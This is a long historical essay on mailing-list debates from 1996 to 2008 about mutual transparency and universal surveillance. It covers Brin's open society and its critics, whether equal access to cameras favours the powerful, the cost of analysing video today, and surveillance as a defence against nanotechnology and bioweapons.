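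Jones showed the Brin debate on slides because the site was down that day. She admitted that when half a dozen people commented on one paragraph, the triangles stretched across the screen. She also said the software could not help when no amount of information would change someone's mind. Later, MeatballWiki's *TransparentSociety* linked to an archived copy of Brin's first chapter, and another page there noted that the software seemed to be down. None of these accounts records what the participants argued.

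### The stranger in Tim May's driveway

On 8 March 1999 a red Mustang stopped in Tim May's private driveway, about fifty yards from his house. May (1999), one of the best-known defenders of anonymity, reported this to the cypherpunks in *Someone taking photos of my house today*. He included the car's licence number, which made a stranger traceable.

Stewart joked that the visitor might be a "crazed David Brin fan increasing transparency". He then said Brin might advise pointing a camera at the driveway, putting its pictures on the internet and storing copies elsewhere. He priced the camera and disk at $50 each and called the result "storm trooper insurance". He added that an anti-Brin version would encrypt the stored pictures. In either version, officers who raided the house could not destroy the evidence. Encryption would also let May decide later whether to publish the pictures, which fits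 Eric Hughes's idea of privacy as selective disclosure.

May answered only that he really disliked Brin, complaining about Brin's comments on mailing lists and his carelessness in crediting other people's ideas. Robert Hettinga, who promoted digital cash, added that Brin had stolen the idea of universal surveillance from the writer Charles Platt. Peter Trei asked which of Platt's stories this was, since he remembered reading a similar one in the 1970s. Hettinga said only that Platt had told him about a conversation with Brin, and that the physicist Gerard O'Neill had described something similar in 1981. The accusation is weak because so many writers had already used the idea.

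Hettinga expected ever smaller private owners to watch the physical world, while most activity online stayed private. He thought anonymous digital cash would make small transactions cheap, and property owners would prevent violence and fraud because both are bad for business. The state would then be unnecessary. Unlike Brin, he did not require the watchers to let anyone watch them. A shopkeeper has good reason to film thieves but little reason to let customers film the stockroom, so Hettinga's world might consist of many small surveillance societies.

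Trei recalled Damon Knight's story *I See You*, in which an inventor distributes a device that can view any place, past or present. The story treats the result as good, but Trei was sceptical. He argued that even if everyone could see everything, a government with a monopoly on force could still rule a disarmed public as a dictatorship, provided it did not mind people knowing.

An anonymous reply, sent through a remailer, described how Knight's inventor hides. He runs his factory by post and pastes a false address over the true one on each letter, using glue that fails after a day or so. Someone who traces a letter back to a mailbag and watches the letters going into it finds none with the right address. The writer admired the trick as an early remailer but thought it would fail, because the inventor's nosy neighbours would look back to see what he had been doing in his workshop all year.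 Like the camera over the keyboard, this gets round the protection by observing what the person does before the message leaves.

Jim Burnes was more hopeful. He imagined microscopic machines drifting into a house through the ventilation, recording video and carrying it back to government archives. A thousand of them could film the same scene from a thousand angles. But citizens could have such machines too, and he thought they could then see far more than the government. He wrote that if people knew even one percent of the corruption in Washington, there might be a revolt the next day.

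Who sees more depends on defences as well as the number of cameras, though Burnes assumed that only the number mattered. A government can seal a building, filter its air and punish anyone who sends a machine inside, while most families can do none of these things. McCluskey's example of the sugar quotas suggests that the revolt is also doubtful. The machines Burnes described do not exist; the Black Hornet, a small spy helicopter that many armies use, is about 17 centimetres long.

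May never accepted that universal watching might protect anyone. In a later post he called the idea that a panopticon is desirable "one of the weirdest mutations of political theory in the past century". The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which an unseen guard could look into every cell. May defined it as everything being watched, which covers both Bentham's prison and Brin's open city, where people could also watch their watchers. Another correspondent replied that such systems mostly fool their operators, who believe they see everything while the people they watch learn to use the gaps.

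### John Gilmore and Brin in 2005

Other cypherpunks found some common ground with Brin. In 2005 pupils in Brick Township, New Jersey, recorded a teacher mistreating a child, and the school responded by banning phones with video cameras. In a comment published in McCullagh (2005), *More on teachers being videotaped, and where to find video*, Gilmore pointed out that schools had filmed children for decades and objected only when children could film the staff.

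Gilmore wrote that he was not arguing for Brin's thesis but thought it deserved study. His rule was that a school district should not record its pupils if they cannot record the school. A school could obey this rule by allowing phones or by taking down its cameras, so someone who wants fewer cameras can accept it as easily as Brin can. Another correspondent said that pupils had also been exposed by their own recording, a video some had posted of themselves wrecking Christmas decorations, and that three faced charges.

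Brin (2005), in *David Brin on transparency, sousveillance and reciprocal accountability*, called Gilmore's reaction cogent and accused the federal government of the greatest increase in secrecy in their lifetimes. He was more afraid of the FBI's ability to avoid being seen than of its ability to see. Steve Mann's movement for filming the powerful went further than Brin had intended, and he admitted that it "Kind of creeps me out", but he preferred it to a world in which everyone was blind. This position is milder than the one Finney attacked in 1996 because it doesn't require anyone to give up encryption.

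### How the forecasts have fared

Clark was right that longer keys would keep senders ahead. In 2020 researchers using the open-source program CADO-NFS factored an RSA challenge number of 829 bits, which took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. By the usual estimate, a 1,024-bit number, a common size for PGP keys in 1998, is about 200 times harder to factor, which a government or a very large company could probably manage. A 2,048-bit number is about 230 billion times harder than the 829-bit one.

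Longer keys protect only new messages, so someone who stored an encrypted e-mail in 1998 may now be able to read it. Quantum computers pose the same danger. Signal began adding protection against them in 2023, and Apple's iMessage followed in 2024.

Encryption has also become ordinary, though not in the way people on the lists expected. In 1996 Mark Grant thought a new internet standard would soon encrypt most traffic, and that patents and export laws were the main obstacles. Both obstacles were largely gone by the end of 2000, but encryption spread mostly through web browsers and messaging apps instead. Bryan Moss had told Clark in July 1998 that most people probably wouldn't adopt encryption even if the government violated their rights. He was right about PGP, which required users to manage their own keys. But in 2016 WhatsApp turned encryption on automatically for its more than one billion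 users. The company cannot read their messages, but it can still learn who is writing to whom.

Finney's forecast about crime has not come true, since roughly four in ten murders in the United States still go unsolved. He correctly expected online pseudonyms to become common, but he was wrong to think that the internet would help change China within a couple of decades. The Chinese government blocks foreign sites and makes users register under their real names, which is the kind of physical control Hanson had warned about.

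The argument about keyboards soon proved correct. In May 1999, two months after the stranger visited May, FBI agents with a court order planted a device in the New Jersey office of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected bookmaker. It recorded his typing, including the password to a file he had encrypted with PGP. Spyware now lets governments do the same remotely, by reading a phone after its owner has unlocked it. But Mark was right about the scale. WhatsApp said in 2019 that attackers using Pegasus, a spyware program from the Israeli company NSO Group, had targeted about 1,400 users, or about one in a million, over roughly two weeks.

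## Does equal access favour the powerful? The March 2000 argument and Bruce Schneier's

Mark argued in 1998 that a government could search everybody's e-mail far more cheaply than it could film everybody typing. In March 2000 two other members of the Extropians list made a similar argument about cost against mutual transparency. Even if everyone could open every camera feed, they said, only people with a lot of computing power would find the pictures that mattered, so equal access would help the strong more than the weak.

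### How the argument started

The thread, titled "Transhuman fascists?", seems to have begun with a question from Daniel Ust, who posted as Technotranscendence. He asked whether there were any websites for fascists who shared the Extropians' enthusiasm for life extension and space colonies. Sandberg had not seen any, and thought fascists cared too much about purity to welcome a future in which people were partly machines.

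On 28 March a member posting as Zero Powers guessed that "Michael" considered him a fascist because he supported gun control and universal transparency. KPJ objected that rulers would keep the cameras for themselves, much as Wei Dai had warned in 1997. Zero Powers replied that he wanted scrutiny to rise with a person's power to meddle in other people's lives. He wanted the president and members of Congress to live in full public view, and the public to learn more about the government than it learned about them. He admitted he was something of a fanatic, and said that if he were in charge there would be no secrets at all.

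Michael Lorrey, evidently the Michael in question, answered that evening. He wrote that surveillance only gathers intelligence, and that its value depends on how much a person can process and how much useless material he can filter out. Lorrey argued that the powerful would have better computers, so they would gain more even with less access than everyone else. Zero Powers replied that nobody would need a powerful computer at home, because the public would maintain a shared database that an old 486 could search about as well as a new Pentium III, just as either could use Google.

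### How much footage could people watch?

Six hours after Lorrey's post, Dan Fabulich, then at Yale, made the same objection in much more detail. In *Surveilance was* (Fabulich 2000), he asked readers to imagine having access to pictures of everyone who might harm them. Most of those people are doing nothing wrong, and the viewer does not know the names or addresses of the rest, or even whether to look for a murder, a theft or money laundering. A person or program has to go through the footage before it is useful.

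Fabulich expected Zero Powers to answer that the whole human race could do the watching. He therefore supposed everyone watched for six hours a day, which he considered generous because most of the footage would be dull. Six hours is a quarter of a day, so people could watch at most a quarter of the footage. They would also watch some of the same feeds, especially celebrities' feeds, so he would have been surprised if they covered even half of that quarter.

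The estimate assumes one camera per person. At any moment a quarter of the population is watching, so if each viewer chooses a different camera, a quarter of the cameras have a viewer. If viewers choose at random, some will pick the same camera, but the share falls only to 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22 percent. If half the viewers are watching a handful of celebrities and the rest choose at random, the share is 1 − e^(−1/8), or about 12 percent, which is close to Fabulich's guess.

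More cameras would make the problem far worse. Lorrey thought a worldwide system would need 100 billion to 500 billion cameras, and that a home computer could handle one to six of them. If six billion people each watched for six hours a day, at most 1.5 percent of the cameras would have a viewer in a system of 100 billion, and at most 0.3 percent in a system of 500 billion.

But people do not have to watch everything to discourage crime. Suppose each burglary has a one in eight chance of a live viewer. A burglar who commits ten has about a 74 percent chance that someone sees at least one. Zero Powers also pointed out that people could record the footage and look at it later. After a burglary the victim knows the address and roughly the time, so she may have to search only a few hours of footage.

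Fabulich replied that someone looking for a murderer would not know whose film to play, or when to start it. This reply is weak if the body's location is known, but good if the victim has disappeared or the killers are still planning the crime. Zero Powers's archive would therefore be much more useful for solving crimes than for preventing them.

### Who would own the computers?

Zero Powers also proposed that watching should be reciprocal. If Zero Powers looked up Fabulich's telephone number, the system would tell Fabulich who had looked, when, how and what he had learned, and would offer him Zero Powers's number in return. This would supply the record of who watched whom that Brin's open city needed. But Fabulich pointed out that the scheme works only for facts that someone has already put into a database. A system that can report whether two people are having sex, and then expose the person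 who asked to the same degree, has to interpret what it observes.

He also noticed that an equal exchange would expose the citizen as much as the president. Zero Powers answered that powerful people's medical records, credit history and friendships would be public from the start, and that viewers would have to trade their own details only for the rest. So many people would want to look at the president that he would have little time to look at any one of them. That would protect them if he read their details himself, but not if his computers could sort through them all.

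The argument then turned to who would run those computers. Zero Powers wanted rulers to search the same servers as everyone else, and accepted that the servers might need artificial intelligence as capable as a person. Fabulich assumed the government would own them and could therefore switch them off or reserve them for an elite. Citizens would still have the cameras but would no longer know which ones to look at. Zero Powers replied that nobody had given the government control of search engines, and suggested independent servers supervised jointly by officials and civilians. The next day Zero Powers compared these servers to Usenet, a network of discussion groups with no central owner.

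Fabulich thought this comparison was backwards. Usenet becomes more useful as more people join, but a server that looks for threats to one person works only about half as well if it has to look for threats to two. He concluded that such servers would be scarce and expensive, so only governments and the rich would have them.

He was probably wrong about this. Most of the work is recognising who is in the pictures and what they are doing, and a computer can do that once for everyone. Suppose it costs $1 million a day to label all the footage from a city and 10 cents to answer one resident's questions about it. A resident paying for the system alone would spend just over $1 million, but a million residents sharing it would spend $1.10 each. Search engines work in much the same way. But Google now handles about nine in ten web searches, which supports Fabulich's other prediction, that a few centres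 would do the work and a government could seize them.

### From unequal knowledge to despotism

Fabulich went well beyond his point about footage, concluding that universal surveillance promotes despotism and that people should prevent it as far as they can. He imagined a small, powerful group whose computers immediately find anyone acting against it. The group makes outrageous demands of an ordinary citizen and tells him that resistance is pointless, and he can see that this is true because he has cameras pointed at the group. Fabulich argued that any initial advantage would grow, because it would help its owners gain more power.

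He later listed three things a person needs to stop wrongdoing: information that it is happening, the ability to recognise it, and enough force to stop it. Mutual transparency guarantees only the information. A ruler who has all three can find two neighbours discussing a revolt and shoot them before anyone else notices, so other citizens never learn how many people agree with them.

The argument is weaker if analysis becomes easy for everyone. Suppose a government can analyse 90 percent of the footage and its critics 1 percent. If better computers raise those figures to 100 and 90 percent, the government still has an advantage, but a small one. Fabulich wrote that differences in computing power would always favour the stronger side. Even if they do, a small difference may not be enough to produce a despot. But some analysis is never complete, such as predicting who will join a protest next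 month, and there a government may keep gaining from more data and faster machines.

Citizens can also pool their computing power and their attention. Lorrey mentioned that people might collaborate on distributed processing, but only as another obstacle to equality. By 2001 the home computers of volunteers in SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of alien life, were doing more calculations per second than the fastest supercomputer. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, volunteers who called themselves Sedition Hunters went through thousands of videos and gave the FBI hundreds of names. This is good evidence that amateurs can solve the problem of which screen to look at. But identifying the offenders did not determine what happened to them, because President Trump pardoned nearly everyone convicted over the riot in January 2025.

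Pooling is also far more difficult once a despot is in power. Fabulich wrote that the opposition would need weapons and organisation as well as numbers, and that the government would shoot anyone who tried to arm or organise. Zero Powers thought Saddam Hussein would last about two minutes in a transparent society, because despots depend on secret police. Fabulich saw no reason why an openly armed police force would not do just as well. Trei (1999) had already made much the same point to the cypherpunks.

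Both men treated force as something a ruler either has or lacks. But a ruler's force depends on whether soldiers obey, which may depend on what they see. On 21 December 1989, Romanian television showed a crowd jeering Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally. The army changed sides the next day, and he fled. But in Beijing that June, soldiers had fired on protesters whom foreign television crews had been filming for weeks. Visibility can help turn an army against a ruler, as Zero Powers hoped, but a ruler whose army stays loyal can survive it.

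Zero Powers had a better argument, as Fabulich quotes him, that the surveillance that makes a despot hard to overthrow should make it just as hard for him to take power. Spike Jones, another member of the list, partly agreed, because he thought the possibility of universal surveillance would motivate people to stop despots early. Fabulich answered that Hitler had won the popular vote. He exaggerated, since the Nazis never won a majority in a free election, but they did become the largest party in parliament while being fairly open about their aims. Zero Powers then said the same thing could not happen in the United States because the constitution forbids it. That is a poor answer, since Germany had a constitution too, and Hitler used its emergency powers.

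Ust described a different failure, which involves no despot. In his example, a gay man lives next to someone who wants to attack him. He can watch the neighbour, but he has so much other footage to watch that he misses the danger. The neighbour kills him in full view, most people change channels, and the courts make only a halfhearted effort. The public has information and recognises the crime, and the police have force, but hardly anyone wants to act. The will to act therefore also belongs on Fabulich's list, and McCluskey's sugar quotas survive because it is missing.

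By 30 March Fabulich had narrowed his claim. He now argued that wherever despotism is possible, a system that strengthens the powerful makes it easier and more likely, and that over fifty or a hundred years despotism is possible anywhere. This version is much easier to defend, but it describes a risk to weigh against the benefits of the cameras. It no longer shows that people should prevent universal surveillance whenever they can.

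### Schneier and Brin in 2008

Bruce Schneier made a similar objection eight years later, without relying on computers. His 2008 *Wired* essay, titled *Privacy and Power* on his own website, gives the example of a police officer who asks to see someone's identification. With a name, the officer can search police databases, open a record or add the person to a watch list. The citizen can ask for the officer's name too, but cannot do anything comparable with it. Schneier also mentions a doctor who tells a patient to undress, where it would make no sense for the patient to reply, "You first, doc."

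Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to him. An amount of information I is worth Iᵖ to a person with power p. If the officer has a p of 2 and the citizen a p of 1, and each knows ten facts about the other, those facts are worth 100 to the officer and 10 to the citizen. If both then learn another ten, the values become 400 and 20, so an equal exchange has widened the gap from 90 to 380.

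The equation is only a metaphor, and nobody has measured the exponent. Although Schneier did not spell this out, it implies that very unequal disclosure could restore the balance, because the citizen could match the officer's original 100 by knowing a hundred facts about him. This supports Zero Powers's idea that scrutiny should rise with power. Schneier recommended something close to that idea: he wanted cameras trained on police officers and on meetings between lawmakers and lobbyists, and he opposed forcing ordinary people to be open.

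Cheaper computers would weaken Fabulich's objection much more than Schneier's. The officer in Schneier's example needs little analysis to use a name, because his advantage comes from what he is allowed to do with it, so the remedy has to come from someone with authority over him. A reader called Karellen argued in the comments on Schneier's essay that Brin's society would provide this, because citizens could inspect every search an officer made, challenge their own records and report him to his superiors or the press. Another reader replied that officers could keep a secret list on paper. Karellen answered, correctly, that a paper list cannot grow very large or reach many people. However, a short list can still ruin the lives of the people on it.

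Schneier's best example shows how much a citizen can gain from a recording. Police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo in 2005 over a shooting in a New York lift. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and Detective Christopher Perino later denied under oath that he had questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and a jury later convicted Perino of perjury. The recording outweighed Perino's word because a court was willing to use it against him.

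In his published reply, Brin asked readers to replace "information" with "secrets" in Schneier's sentence about the exponent. He thought the new version was at least as plausible and more frightening, since powerful people can also do more with their secrets. This is a good reply to anyone who wants equal privacy. But if power multiplies the value of both information and secrecy, any rule that treats everyone alike will favour the powerful, whether it requires openness or protects privacy. Brin's argument therefore does little to weaken Schneier's proposal for unequal rules.

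Brin also argued that free societies already dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another. Regulators watch business magnates, unions watch managers, and people who are weak alone can join campaigning organisations to combine their power. He had high hopes for "smart mobs", groups that organise themselves quickly with phones and the internet.

This works as long as the elites remain rivals. The government, Congress and the telephone companies ended up on the same side over the National Security Agency's warrantless eavesdropping, which Schneier had cited as an example of surveillance that fosters control. In July 2008, four months after the exchange, Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over their help with the eavesdropping, and judges dismissed lawsuits that campaigning organisations had brought.

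Brin challenged Schneier to name one occasion when elites had let themselves be blinded. Brin (2008), in *science technology transparency games*, complained that critics still mistook his book for an attack on privacy, and Brin (2010) asked libertarians how they could restrict government surveillance without first gaining the power to supervise it. A later case supports both sides. In 2019 San Francisco's elected supervisors banned the city's police from using face recognition, so officials sometimes agree to see less. But in 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run searches for them, and outsiders had to look into police records to find out whether officers were obeying the ban.

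Daniel Weitzner, an internet policy specialist, suggested another remedy at a conference that May. He argued that people cannot foresee how others will use their information when they hand it over, so they should be able to see and correct any information used to make decisions about them (Grossman, 2008). That would help the person on the watch list more than learning the officer's name would.

### What computers can recognise now

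In 2000 Fabulich wrote that a computer could not reliably tell a film of a shooting from pornography. He thought a machine ten million times faster would not help, because nobody knew how to describe a person as arithmetic on a grid of numbers. From about 2012, programmers trained neural networks on millions of labelled pictures without ever writing such a description. By 2025 anyone could give a commercial model a video and ask in plain English whether it showed a man climbing through a window.

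The price of analysing video has fallen far enough to remove much of Fabulich's bottleneck. In 2025, analysing an hour of video at one frame per second cost about ten cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, or $2.40 a day for a camera that never stopped recording. For a street of fifty households with ten cameras, the analysis would cost each household about 50 cents a day, and less if the cameras recorded only when something moved. Analysing one camera for each of about 340 million Americans would cost about $816 million a day, or nearly $300 billion a year. A large government could just about afford that, but no private group could.

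People who do not want a company to know what they are looking for can also run free models on a home computer. Mike Wiik imagined in April 2000 that every piece of technology would eventually report on its owner. A dissident who pays an online service to identify policemen takes a similar risk, because the company may keep her request and the police may be able to obtain it.

Programs still make mistakes. France tested automated analysis around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and an official evaluation found that it detected people in forbidden areas fairly well but did badly with abandoned objects. When a crime is rare, even an accurate program can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one hour of footage in a million shows a violent crime, and a program catches 99 percent of such hours but raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the others. A million hours would produce about one real alarm and 1,000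 false ones. A police force can pay staff to check them, while a neighbourhood needs volunteers. A government that does not mind punishing innocent people can skip much of the checking. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that a police system in Xinjiang, in western China, flagged residents for using too much electricity or avoiding their front doors.

The larger inequality is now in what people can search. Anyone can pay about $30 a month for PimEyes, a website that searches the public web for pictures of a face. In 2025 American immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a stranger's face with some 200 million government photographs. A bystander can film an agent using the app, but PimEyes is of little help if the agent is wearing a mask. Activists have used artificial intelligence to fill in the covered part of agents' faces before searching for them. The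 program guesses what is under the mask, so it can easily lead them to the wrong person.

Licence-plate cameras show the same difference on a national scale. The American company Flock Safety supplies them to thousands of police forces, many of which can search one another's cameras. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation concerning the fetus. No private citizen could have made that search. But the system had logged it, and reporters discovered it by requesting the logs, which police forces had to release. Zero Powers proposed automatically notifying the target of every search, which would be faster than relying on reporters to request the logs.

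In November 2025 a county judge in Washington State went further and ruled that pictures from two cities' Flock cameras were themselves public records. Equal access of this kind would let a stalker look for his victim's car as easily as a resident could check on the police. Several cities in the state switched off their cameras that year, some because they worried about having to release the pictures.

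## Surveillance as protection against mass destruction, 2000 to 2006

In March 2000, Dan Fabulich and Zero Powers disagreed about whether cameras would help a despot or bring him down. Five months later the Extropians were discussing cameras as protection against mass destruction. In *The World in 2050*, Bostrom (2000) imagined a worldwide surveillance network that exists mainly to stop a lone fanatic from destroying all life on Earth. Citizens can also watch the people who run the network, much as in David Brin's case for mutual transparency, but the only purpose of this is to prevent abuse.

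### A broadcast from 2050

Bostrom wrote the essay for a contest run by *The Economist* and the oil company Shell, which had a $20,000 prize and a 3,000-word limit. Hanson had told the list about the contest in July, in *Economist essay contest on 2050*. Several Extropians entered, and in October Greg Burch announced that one of them, Bill Douglass of Houston, had won.

Bostrom's entry is the script of an imaginary BBC discussion set in August 2050. The guests are Emily Brown, who runs Cisco Systems, Chun Ten, technology editor of *The Economist*, and Neil Brigge, a philosopher. By then, engineers can build machines as small as bacteria that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. The Extropians called a runaway swarm of such machines "gray goo". Nobody has a defence against it, and Chun says that without the surveillance network, some terrorist group or "scientifically-literate madman"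 might have wiped out intelligent life long ago.

Chun explains how the network grew. Companies were already monitoring customers, the police public places, and armies foreign countries. Cameras the size of gnats became cheap, and somebody connected them to databases and face-recognition software. Governments also came to believe that they had to control nanotechnology, partly because they had learned to trust "idea futures", which Hanson had promoted for years as a way to bet on future events. Neil adds the grimmer reason that attackers with genetically engineered viruses killed millions in the 2010s and 2020s.

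Nobody on the programme mentions a vote. Emily says that people quickly got used to the idea that anyone interested can find out everything they do. She compares it to a nudist colony, where embarrassment wears off once everybody is naked. She says people have learned that their neighbours have the same small vices and have become more tolerant. Brin hoped for this tolerance, and Emily describes it as already achieved. Chun insists that the public must be able to "watch who's watching us".

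Consent is weaker abroad. The leading powers keep nanotechnology to themselves, and Emily reports "rumblings" that the system is a plot to protect their monopoly. She accepts the monopoly until someone develops a reliable defence, but says the people it excludes are owed far more compensation than they get.

The monopoly also conflicts with the openness that Emily describes. If anyone can find out everything, a terrorist can watch engineers building the forbidden machines and learn to build them. To prevent this, the leading powers would have to close their laboratories to public view, so the public could not watch the most dangerous work. None of the three guests notices this problem, which limits how far mutual transparency can go in any society that depends on keeping a technology secret.

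Neil is the least confident of the three. He points out that a single breach anywhere would be enough. To use invented numbers, if somebody tried once a year and the network stopped 99 percent of attempts, the chance of getting through fifty years would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. At 99.9 percent, it would be about 95 percent. Neil also suspects that his own civilization may have been lucky, since the ones that destroyed themselves have nobody left to discuss it. Fifty years of survival is therefore poor evidence that the network works. A record of the plots caught, and of any discovered too late, would be better evidence.

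Neil also worries that someone will invent a way to fool the network. Intelligence agencies in 2050 are discussing whether to monitor and prevent research into counter-surveillance, but he asks how anyone could tell which research might lead to it. It could come from a new material or a new kind of computer. Surveillance of weapons could therefore grow into surveillance of science in general.

The betting markets cannot show how large the danger is, because nobody would bet that civilization will end when a winner could not collect. People could still bet on smaller events, such as whether police will find an illegal machine within a year, and Bostrom's politicians could have learned something from the prices.

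Bostrom presented the network as a temporary measure. Neil wants to move quickly towards greater-than-human intelligence, which he thinks people need to build defences against nanotechnology, and the network is meant to keep everyone alive in the meantime. The Foresight Institute's *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech*, a short notice of the essay, quoted this closing plea.

### Finney's objection and Bostrom's answer

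Hal Finney liked the essay, but on 14 August he told the list that he was "not a big fan of transparency". He wasn't thrilled that Bostrom had relied on "that social convention" to explain why the world had survived. He granted that a short dialogue was not the place to defend transparency, but he was uncomfortable that the panellists endorsed a technology he thought brought serious problems.

Bostrom answered about two hours later. He wrote that it was "more than a mere convention", because the essay described an actual network and major powers willing to enforce laws against proliferation. He also challenged Finney to name any technological solution to the goo problem that had no potentially serious complications. He said he had chosen surveillance because it gave him a reasonably realistic world in which he could discuss many other transhumanist ideas.

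The first part of Bostrom's answer departs from the earlier debate by accepting the use of force. Finney had complained in 1998 that complete openness would eventually require force, and Brin had preferred to talk about shame and good manners. In Bostrom's scenario the great powers, whom Brin had most wanted to restrain, do the enforcing.

The challenge was fair, but it doesn't show that surveillance is the best solution, because surveillance may have worse complications than the alternatives. Eric Drexler had suggested other solutions in 1986, including sealed laboratories and machines designed to be unable to copy themselves. Bostrom did not compare these with his network, and a 3,000-word contest entry left him little room to do so. He warned readers not to put too much weight on the timetable and some of the other details.

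Finney objected even though he took the danger seriously. Three months earlier, in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), he had criticised a technical paper by Robert Freitas, an authority on medical nanotechnology, for making the danger look too small. Freitas calculated that machines consuming the biosphere would give off so much heat that they would have to work slowly to avoid notice. If they released 100 megajoules for every kilogram they converted, and warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

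Finney thought it absurd that nobody would notice the machines for 20 months, regardless of any change in temperature. He also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules of heat released per kilogram. For a given amount of warming, the time needed is proportional to this figure, so more efficient machines can work faster without causing more warming. Plants release 38 megajoules per kilogram. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules, a faster scenario in the paper would take about three weeks instead of seven months. Drexler and another nanotechnologist, Ralph Merkle, thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. Finney therefore took the threat more seriously than Freitas did, but he still disliked the remedy that Bostrom gave his characters.

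### The claim attributed to Conrad Schneiker

The argument returned in December 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. Phil Osborn, a libertarian who wrote that he worked in the security industry, suggested a reason for the war to the Extropians in a post that Samantha Atkins quotes. He said Conrad Schneiker had argued in 1978 that the power to destroy was growing exponentially and outpacing the power to defend, so a high-tech society could survive only with universal surveillance. Osborn asked readers to suppose that President Bush and his advisers understood this. Iraq would then be a convenient place to start imposing surveillance on the world.

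Schneiker was a real researcher. In *Scanning tunnelling engineering*, he, Hameroff and colleagues expected a new kind of microscope to help engineers build molecule-sized structures. But the evidence for what he said about surveillance is Osborn's memory of a conversation more than twenty years earlier. Osborn first told the story to the list in March 2000, and dated it to about 1979, at monthly parties held by a libertarian business. He was not an especially cautious witness, since in the same post he accused the novelist Jim Halperin of belonging to a conspiracy of technocrats. His two versions of the story agree about the argument, however. If they are accurate, Schneiker reached it almost twenty years before Brin's article, and for a reason that had little to do with keeping officials honest.

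In the March 2000 version, Osborn wrote that the price of annihilating the whole species would keep falling exponentially. If, for illustration, it costs a trillion dollars today and halves every two years, it will be less than a thousand dollars in sixty years. Schneiker's conclusion depends on the price of protection falling more slowly than this. Osborn gave no figures for either price.

Spike Jones had never heard of Schneiker, but wrote that he had "come to exactly the same conclusion" after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck full of fertiliser and fuel. He argued that every society has a few extreme people who dream of killing as many others as possible, and that technology lets each of them do more damage over time. He wrote that "Terrorists take away our right to privacy," and predicted universal surveillance whatever path the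 future took.

Some invented numbers show why a very small minority can matter. If one person in 100 million would kill everyone given the means, there would be 60 such people among the six billion then alive. If each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent a year, the authorities would have to stop more than 98 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. But the result depends on the assumed 1 percent chance, and no private person in 2002 had any way to kill everyone. McVeigh's fertiliser bomb was not a step towards that ability, because its effects could not spread from one city to the next.

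Atkins objected to being offered a choice between "hell and non-existence" and said she would take the third choice, without saying what it was.

### Watching for weapons instead of people

On Christmas Day, Eugen Leitl told Spike that the conclusion "doesn't follow", because it does not matter how many people want to commit mass murder if they cannot do it. He counted only a few really destructive technologies: explosives, nuclear weapons, nerve agents and biological agents. For the time being, he thought, people could clearly discount machines that eat the biosphere. He also called blanket surveillance one of the worst ways to prevent casualties, especially if a machine can deliver a tiny package that kills on a large scale.

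Leitl recommended spreading people out so that no single attack could reach many of them. Once people were dispersed, he wrote, the threats would "diminish almost to zero". They would meet through lifelike images sent over fast networks, and he thought money should go into building those networks. He also wanted sensors everywhere to detect dangerous agents and immediately warn people nearby. Physical barriers would add further protection, from gloves and masks to sealed habitats that recycle their own air and water.

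This reply is strong for bombs and nerve gas, which kill people who are close together, but weaker for infectious disease. If each patient infects three others, people have to cut their risky contacts by more than two thirds before an epidemic shrinks. Many office workers managed something like that in 2020 by meeting over video, but nurses, farm workers and delivery drivers could not. Dispersal would be almost useless against self-copying machines, which could spread from one settlement to the next by consuming the material between them. Leitl and Bostrom were partly answering different questions, because Leitl had set aside the one weapon that Bostrom's network was meant to stop.

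Leitl's sensors would monitor the environment rather than people, which makes them much easier to reconcile with privacy. The Extropians had already argued about whether such sensors could work when they discussed Freitas's paper in May 2000. Freitas had recommended constant surveillance of the natural world for signs of the machines. One member suggested satellites that would check each place for hot spots every few hours or days. Leitl replied that the first machines would hide and disperse before they became aggressive, so a satellite might not detect them until it was too late. He wanted a mesh of sensors and rapid defences over the entire landscape.

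Freitas had calculated what the most thorough version would require. The Earth has about 3 × 10²⁶ cells belonging to plants, animals and other complex organisms. Checking each one for 100 seconds a year would take about 10²¹ microscopic robots, which would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Finney accepted the arithmetic but objected that such a fleet would be among the most advanced products of nanotechnology, while the machines it had to stop could be crude. By the time anyone could build it, he wrote, gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over".

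For this reason, the case for watching people is strongest during the years when an attack is possible but a shield is not, which is the period Bostrom's characters live in. Sensors also have to be designed to detect particular threats. The US programme BioWatch, which began sampling the air of big cities for dangerous germs in 2003, has raised dozens of false alarms, many caused by harmless relatives of those germs.

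### What to look for, and who would look

Without rejecting the conclusion, Brett Paatsch asked what "universal" meant. It might mean that everyone is watched to some extent, which he thought the world was perhaps already approaching, or that everyone is watched completely, like a prisoner in Jeremy Bentham's jail. In every scenario he could think of, some people would be watched more than others.

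He then asked what the watchers would have to detect. His examples were someone building a polio virus in a back shed, an amateur making a bomb from instructions on the internet, an engineer selling designs for a molecular assembler to a rogue regime, and a quantum computer engineer with a grudge against the financial markets. That summer, scientists in New York State had announced that they had made polio virus from pieces of DNA ordered by post.

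These people would leave very different traces. A bomb maker has to buy chemicals in quantity, so shops can report suspicious purchases. In 2002 a virus builder had to order DNA from a handful of companies, which could check the orders. Neither measure requires a camera in anyone's home. The engineer selling designs only has to send a file, and to catch him the authorities would have to read everyone's messages or already know whom to suspect. The amount of surveillance a society needs therefore depends on whether the dangerous step involves materials or only information. The term "universal surveillance" covers both cases without distinguishing them, but the difference decides whether strong encryption could remain legal.

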